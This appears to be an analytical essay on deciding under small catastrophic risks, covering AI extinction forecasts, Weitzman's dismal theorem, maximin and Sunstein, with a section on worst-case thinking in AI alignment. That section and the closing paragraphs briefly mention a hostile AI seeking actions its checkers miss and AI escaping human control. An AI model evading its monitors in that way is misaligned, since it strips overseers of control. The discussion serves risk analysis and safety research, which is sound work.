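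Perrier treats the chance of crossing the critical level as nearly equal to the chance of catastrophe, but this holds only if losses are enormous as soon as the system crosses. In the worked example, the system's state grows with the square root of its distance past the critical level. If loss is proportional to that state, doubling the loss requires going four times as far past the level, so crossing could be much likelier than catastrophe. The chance of crossing is still an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which quantity matters and where its critical level lies. Perrier leaves open which quantity matters and uses no data.

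### Is any such number justified?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to base an estimate on. Another way is by deduction from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop.

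That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guessing. They point to the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. When the forecasters explained their reasoning, most speculated about possible futures much as anyone else might.

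A forecaster with an excellent record on elections can still greatly exaggerate the risk of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two differ only on rare events, and each such forecast barely affects their scores. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

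Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk may be too high. Many AI researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can easily conclude that the change might be bad. Forecasting AI risk may also attract people who already think the risk is high. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

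Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or in their further claim that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader thought governments should check that their policies would also work well if the risk were high.

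Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and think a democratic government needs reasons that most people could accept. That principle is about when governments may act, and it doesn't make the risk any lower. Someone who thinks developers should have to show their product is safe could accept everything the essay says about forecasts and still reach the opposite conclusion.

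### Is 1% a natural minimum?

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* disputes the common feeling that it is unreasonable to give an unprecedented disaster less than about a 1% chance. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay argues that large systems, even complicated ones, usually have probabilities close to 0 or 1. It adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

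The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda had argued that however large the system is, the person reasoning about it is a small system and may be mistaken. The essay replies that strong evidence should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or finds a definite error. It compares Nanda's view to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe.

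Nanda makes essentially the same point as Ord and colleagues, and the coin example shows why it matters. The chance of 40 heads in a row is about one in a trillion only if the coins are fair and independent. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a prankster has replaced them all with double-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is about one in 1,000, even though the calculation for fair coins is correct.

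Estimates can still be lower than 1%. Ord and colleagues' example ended at one in a million, and they repeat Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people could not run lotteries if they could not predict probabilities below that. A fixed minimum also produces absurd totals, because someone who gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unprecedented disasters would expect five of them to happen.

A reader of the essay gave a better reason for estimating a few per cent. He could not rule out several specific ways AI might cause disaster, such as a system trained towards the wrong goal or a person deliberately building a destructive one, and their small probabilities added up. But he wondered whether he had good arguments for each or just disliked writing zero.

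Doubt about a reassuring argument can justify a 1% risk estimate, but only under specific assumptions, such as a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. Those probabilities may be reasonable for advanced AI, though they would be absurd for a lottery, and anyone who uses 1% as a minimum has to defend both.

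## When should the worst case decide what is done?

Even a trustworthy estimate of a small risk doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose a government's advisers put the chance that a powerful new technology is dangerous at 0.5%. The government can let companies release it freely, require safeguards that reduce both the profits and the possible damage, or ban it. The table gives invented results in billions of dollars.

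| Action | Result if safe (99.5%) | Result if dangerous (0.5%) | Expected value | Largest regret | Chance of losing over $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | +100 | −5,000 | +74.5 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Release with safeguards | +60 | −70 | +59.4 | 70 | None |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | None |

An official who wants the highest expected value lets companies release the technology freely. She would switch to safeguards if the chance of danger exceeded about 0.8%, and to a ban if it exceeded 46%.

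Maximin means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. An official who follows it bans the technology, because a ban is the only one of the three actions that can't lose money. She ignores probabilities, so she would still impose the ban if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. She would also impose it if safeguards limited the damage to a single dollar.

Regret is the difference between an action's outcome and the best outcome possible in the same circumstances. If the technology is safe, safeguards cost $40 billion in lost gains and a ban costs $100 billion. If it is dangerous, safeguards lose $70 billion more than a ban. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is safeguards.

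Under this rule, removing a rejected option can, strangely, change the choice between the remaining ones. If free release were impossible, the best result in the safe case would be $60 billion, and the ban's largest regret would also fall to $60 billion. The official would then prefer the ban to safeguards, even though she had already rejected free release.

She could also cap the probability of ruin and choose the action with the highest expected value among those that stay below the cap. If ruin means losing over $1 trillion and the cap is 0.1%, she chooses safeguards. With a cap of 1%, she allows free release. Like a bank's value at risk, the cap doesn't measure how far losses exceed the $1 trillion threshold. She also can't use it to choose an action when every available action exceeds the cap.

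### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst cases may determine the decision even for someone who decides by expected value. He called his result the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Weitzman started from the common assumption that a dollar is worth more to people who have less. Under constant relative risk aversion, the value of a little extra consumption (marginal utility) is C^(−η), where C is future consumption relative to today's and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. He took η to be about 2, so people living on a tenth of today's consumption would value an extra dollar about 100 times as much as we do.

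To find what a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is worth now, an economist averages marginal utility over all possible futures and applies a discount for time. Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The average, before discounting, is:

E[C^(−η)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This is finite for any s but rises very fast as s increases. With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 1.6 at s = 0.5, 7.4 at s = 1, and about 66 million at s = 3.

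Economists don't know s and have to estimate it from limited data. Someone who is 99% sure that s is 0.5, but allows a 1% chance that it is 3, gets an average of about 660,000. Weitzman let s take any positive value and calculated how probable each value is after n observations. Averaging the bell curves for all those values gives a Student t distribution, a fat-tailed curve of the kind that describes trading losses better than a normal curve does.

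For large x, the probability density of a fall of size x in the logarithm of consumption shrinks like 1/x^(n+k), where k reflects how much people knew before they saw the data. Marginal utility grows like e^(ηx). Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of x, so expected marginal utility is infinite. If n + k is 10 and η is 2, the product of density and marginal utility is smallest at x = 5 and about ten million times larger at x = 20. More data moves this minimum to a larger x, but no finite amount of data removes it.

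At x = 20, people would consume two billionths of what they do today, which is too little to live on. Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption, the level at which people die and no further loss is possible. He based it on λ, a "value of a statistical life" for a whole society, which measures how much consumption the society would give up for a small reduction in the chance of its own destruction. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ).

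Studies of individuals suggest a λ of about 100 times a person's consumption, which puts the floor at 1% of today's level. Weitzman thought that civilisation was probably worth far more, and also tried 1,000. In that case, he calculated, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. When η is 2, his equations reduce to a simple formula for the share people should give up, where q is the probability of the catastrophe:

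share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

| Value of λ | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Economists usually ignore very improbable outcomes because they assume that including them would hardly change the result. Weitzman showed that this assumption can fail when nothing limits the damage. Setting a limit on the damage makes every answer finite, but the answer then depends on a number that Weitzman hoped to know to within a factor of ten at best.

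His climate figures have held up less well than the theorem. He combined 22 studies, added an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries, though he called such figures "unbelievably crude". The IPCC's 2021 range for climate sensitivity suggests that much warming is less likely, but that measure leaves out some of the slow carbon releases that worried him.

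### What Nordhaus disputed

The economist William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under "limited" conditions. He examined those conditions in more detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Marginal utility has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic, because a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

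For the worst case to decide, the tail also has to be very fat. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability of a collapse in consumption follows a power law, and the average stays finite as long as η is less than the power-law exponent plus one. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2, or 2.4 for the very largest collapses. η would then have to be above 5.2 or 3.4 for the average to be infinite, but economists usually put it near 2.

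That evidence is weaker for a worldwide catastrophe. A country in collapse can still import food and receive aid from countries that are doing well, and economic databases contain no cases of human extinction.

Nordhaus added that a physical limit on warming would also make the average finite, and he used ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue that climate sensitivity can't exceed about 12 °C. He pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could be done about the worst asteroids, their probability should not affect what a government does, however large the expected loss.

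He also proposed a practical test. Suppose planners ban buildings within 100 metres of a fault line after considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. They then repeat the analysis with once-in-1,000-year and once-in-10,000-year earthquakes included. If the best distance hardly changes, they can stop adding rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the rarest earthquakes are determining the decision. A regulator could test a rule on AI in the same way, by adding rarer and rarer disasters to see whether the best rule changes.

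Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied to Nordhaus's first paper that the infinity is easy to remove, but the result then depends on how it is removed. Nordhaus's own model assumed that damage rises with roughly the square of warming. Other formulas fit the small amounts of warming seen so far equally well, and some of them imply much deeper cuts in emissions.

Weitzman also doubted that governments could wait, learn and change course, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century. He took a position between abandoning cost-benefit analysis and using it as usual, and recommended publishing results for several assumptions about extreme damage.

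Nordhaus was right that an infinite expected loss requires assumptions few people would accept. But his objections don't remove the dependence on λ in the table above, which makes it hard to choose a budget.

Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement". Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying, but admitted this might be "little more than raw intuition".

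On Weitzman's reasoning, a danger becomes more serious the less anyone knows about it. The forum user bgarfinkel noticed a similar pattern among people who study existential risks, who worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thought a first guess of about 10% could be reasonable for several of them. If such guesses are right on average, thorough study should rule out about nine in ten of these dangers, and those that nobody can study will remain the most worrying. That is a reason to fund research before very expensive precautions.

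### Tiny chances of vast harm

Nordhaus's asteroid resembles a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and says that otherwise he will use secret powers to kill a quadrillion people. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you become more sceptical, he can threaten more people.

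One answer is to limit how bad any outcome can be, as Weitzman did with his floor. Another is that larger threats are less believable, so the probability may fall faster than the harm rises, whereas in the dismal theorem it falls more slowly. A third is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but an analyst could then exclude a danger by dividing it into less likely scenarios. With a cut-off of one in a million, she could exclude a one-in-100,000 risk by listing it as 100 equally likely scenarios.

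Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk are much too high for this puzzle to apply to them directly. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, which is about an American household's yearly chance of a reported fire, a risk that households insure against.

The puzzle is more relevant to small reductions in the risk. Gowers gave his figure of eight million expected lives while describing the views of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably achieve much more than mathematicians can, but wants "all hands on deck". Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried he should be.

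If his "0.1%" means a thousandth of a 10% risk, rather than 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is only about 830,000. Both figures assume that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, which nobody has measured. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of achieving a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

This method makes almost any effort that could conceivably affect the risk of extinction look worthwhile, so it is little help in choosing between a mathematics institute and a treaty campaign. Someone with a limited budget needs to know which would reduce the risk more per dollar. For a whole society, though, the method does support large spending. With λ at 100, Weitzman's formula implies giving up about 9% of a year's consumption to remove a 0.1% chance of extinction.

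### When maximin is reasonable

A ban looked safe in the first table because the table left out the benefits a ban might prevent, such as the pandemic cure that Bates mentioned. Suppose that without the technology there is a small chance of a pandemic costing $8 trillion. The ban now has the worst possible result of the three actions. An official who follows maximin therefore chooses safeguards instead, so her decision depends on which disasters she listed.

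The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection for more than twenty years. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he wrote that a strong duty of precaution is "literally paralyzing" because regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks.

He does not reject worst-case reasoning altogether. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considered the rule generally a bad one for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, but found it attractive under four conditions:

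- The worst case is very bad and fairly probable.
- The worst case is very improbable, but so bad that removing it is worthwhile even on expected value.
- The distribution has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Under the first two conditions, calculating expected value would often lead to the same decision as planning for the worst case. Fat tails also matter because of the probability they give to extreme outcomes. Only the last condition requires a rule that ignores probability. Economists call this condition Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

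*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses that condition using an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot. The other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second option seems sensible. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, and that the second option would almost certainly end in the slap, you might well choose the first.

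Gardiner took three of his conditions for maximin from the philosopher John Rawls. The person choosing must be unable to estimate the probabilities, care little about any gain above what the safest option guarantees, and be hardly able to accept the worst results of the other options. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable results. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters about whether the probabilities are unknowable. The condition about gains may be the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might give up the benefits of advanced AI without much regret, but a patient whose illness AI might help cure would be giving up a great deal.

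Sunstein has not settled the matter for AI either, and he asks decision theorists for help. He warns that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems if doing so is very costly, sacrifices large benefits or creates new dangers that nobody can quantify.

### Caution at every step

Worst-case reasoning can also mislead when analysts apply it to each part of a calculation separately. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser examined how American agencies estimated cancer risks in 1986. The Environmental Protection Agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound". To get one, it might assume that factories always ran at full capacity and that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

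If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning chemical, risk estimates differed by a factor of 35,000 depending on which of two values analysts chose for each of three factors. The agency's managers usually saw only the upper bound.

The same thing happens with percentiles. Suppose an analyst multiplies the 95th percentiles of five independent, equally spread lognormal factors. The true product has only about a one-in-8,500 chance of exceeding her result, so her bound is far stricter than 95%. If the factors always rise and fall together, however, her result is the 95th percentile of the product. An accurate bound has to come from the distribution of the whole product, including any links between the factors.

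Being more cautious about some risks than others can also lead to deaths. One chemical might cause 10 deaths a year and another 50. If analysts overstate the first risk 32 times and the second twice, the first seems to cause 320 deaths and the second 100, and the agency spends its money on the less deadly one. A government could make the same mistake if it compared a worst case for AI, built on several cautious assumptions, with a best estimate for pandemics.

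### Worst cases in AI alignment

Researchers who try to make AI systems behave as intended often assume that things will go badly. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in his 2021 post *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* that people confuse several reasons for doing so. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Example | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
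|---|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for the worst | A hostile AI looks for a harmful action that its checkers will miss | A strange action is just what such a search would find |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most systems that training could produce are unsafe | We disagree about the probabilities, so let's discuss those |
| The solution should work everywhere | A cryptographer assumes that someone reads every message | It is unlikely, but a method that copes with it will also work in easier cases |
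| Work does most good in bad cases | Someone who thinks disaster unlikely studies worlds where it is an even chance | It is unlikely, but my work matters most there |
| Many small dangers add up | A terrorist joins the team that labels training data | It probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |

Another reason to focus on the worst case is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to work on cases where they do. The presence of an opponent, a mostly bad set of possibilities and people's habitual optimism are reasons to believe that things will go badly. The others are reasons to work on those cases, and someone can act on them while thinking that disaster is improbable.

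The argument about where work does most good assumes that the chance of avoiding disaster rises along an S-shaped curve (the logistic function) as researchers make progress. A small step forward changes that chance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of disaster. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in the first case. By the same reasoning, a researcher who thinks disaster very likely should concentrate on worlds that are safer than she expects.

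Readers of a paper about a frightening scenario could easily mistake the scenario for a forecast, as people did with RCP8.5. Researchers could prevent this by saying why they chose to study the scenario.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argued that evidence about alignment should put a bound on the worst outcomes. Ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, but if a system passes 99.9% of tests, the important information is in the 0.1% it failed. Aviation authorities aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Navaie didn't propose such a figure for AI because nobody has the accident records to support one. He asked instead for stricter evidence as the possible harm grows.

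Navaie scored ten alignment papers as a first check of current practice. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, and none cited independent verification of its main claim. With so few papers and only one scorer, the true share reporting worst-case or adversarial results could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose AI system might encounter, so a complete bound is impossible. The proposed code would make safety claims easier to check, but would not certify that a system is safe. It does not specify what a company should do when it can't produce the evidence. Always holding back would be following maximin, with the problems that Sunstein describes, while always going ahead would ignore unlikely but catastrophic outcomes.

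### Preparing without a good estimate

Some people would avoid the problem by building resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, however likely that harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the estimates too unreliable to guide policy, want measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Examples include fixing software flaws faster and monitoring better for new diseases, which people need even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

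A climate campaigner's *Notes from the other existential risk* offers some support from history. Climate activists long treated adaptation, such as building sea walls, as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness". He later changed his mind, but adaptation had started late and remains underfunded. The essay also quotes researchers at GovAI, who argue that controlling which AI systems people build becomes harder as the number of developers grows. They want society to adapt as a complement to prevention.

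Resilience requires less precise estimates, but it still requires some. In the first table, safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of danger is above 0.8%, so the official only has to decide whether the chance is above or below that figure. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis, and it sometimes removes the need for a probability altogether. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall.

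Extinction and a permanent loss of control are harder cases, because nobody could recover afterwards. Resilience can make them less likely, for example by making it harder for an AI system to break into power stations, but a government deciding how much to spend on that again has to compare costs with probabilities.

### Stating worst cases in public

Frightening stories can make people overestimate small risks. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011) describes an experiment by Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students said they would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional account of cancer.

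The climate campaigner thinks that, over the longer term, constant warnings of doom produced "denial and helplessness", and advises starting with harms that people already notice. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were worried about job losses and 27% about AI systems going rogue. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, by a writer on AI, similarly argues for describing the problem as solvable and giving people something useful to do now.

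The experiment measured a single answer straight after a story, while the campaigner is describing years of messages, so both could be right. The campaigner's evidence is personal experience, which can't show whether a calmer campaign would have done better. That evidence is also about which message to lead with, and isn't a reason to withhold a worst case from people who ask for it.

The campaigner also regrets that activists let the 1.5 °C target come to be seen as a cliff edge, when scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, activists had to explain that not all was lost, and began saying that every fraction of a degree matters.

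There might be a level of ability at which an AI system could escape human control for good. Nobody knows where that level is, so any threshold that a developer or campaigner names is a guess. If a model passes that threshold and nothing happens, people may dismiss the next warning. A developer could make this less likely by publishing how its estimate of the risk changes with each model, so that people see the threshold as part of a rising trend.
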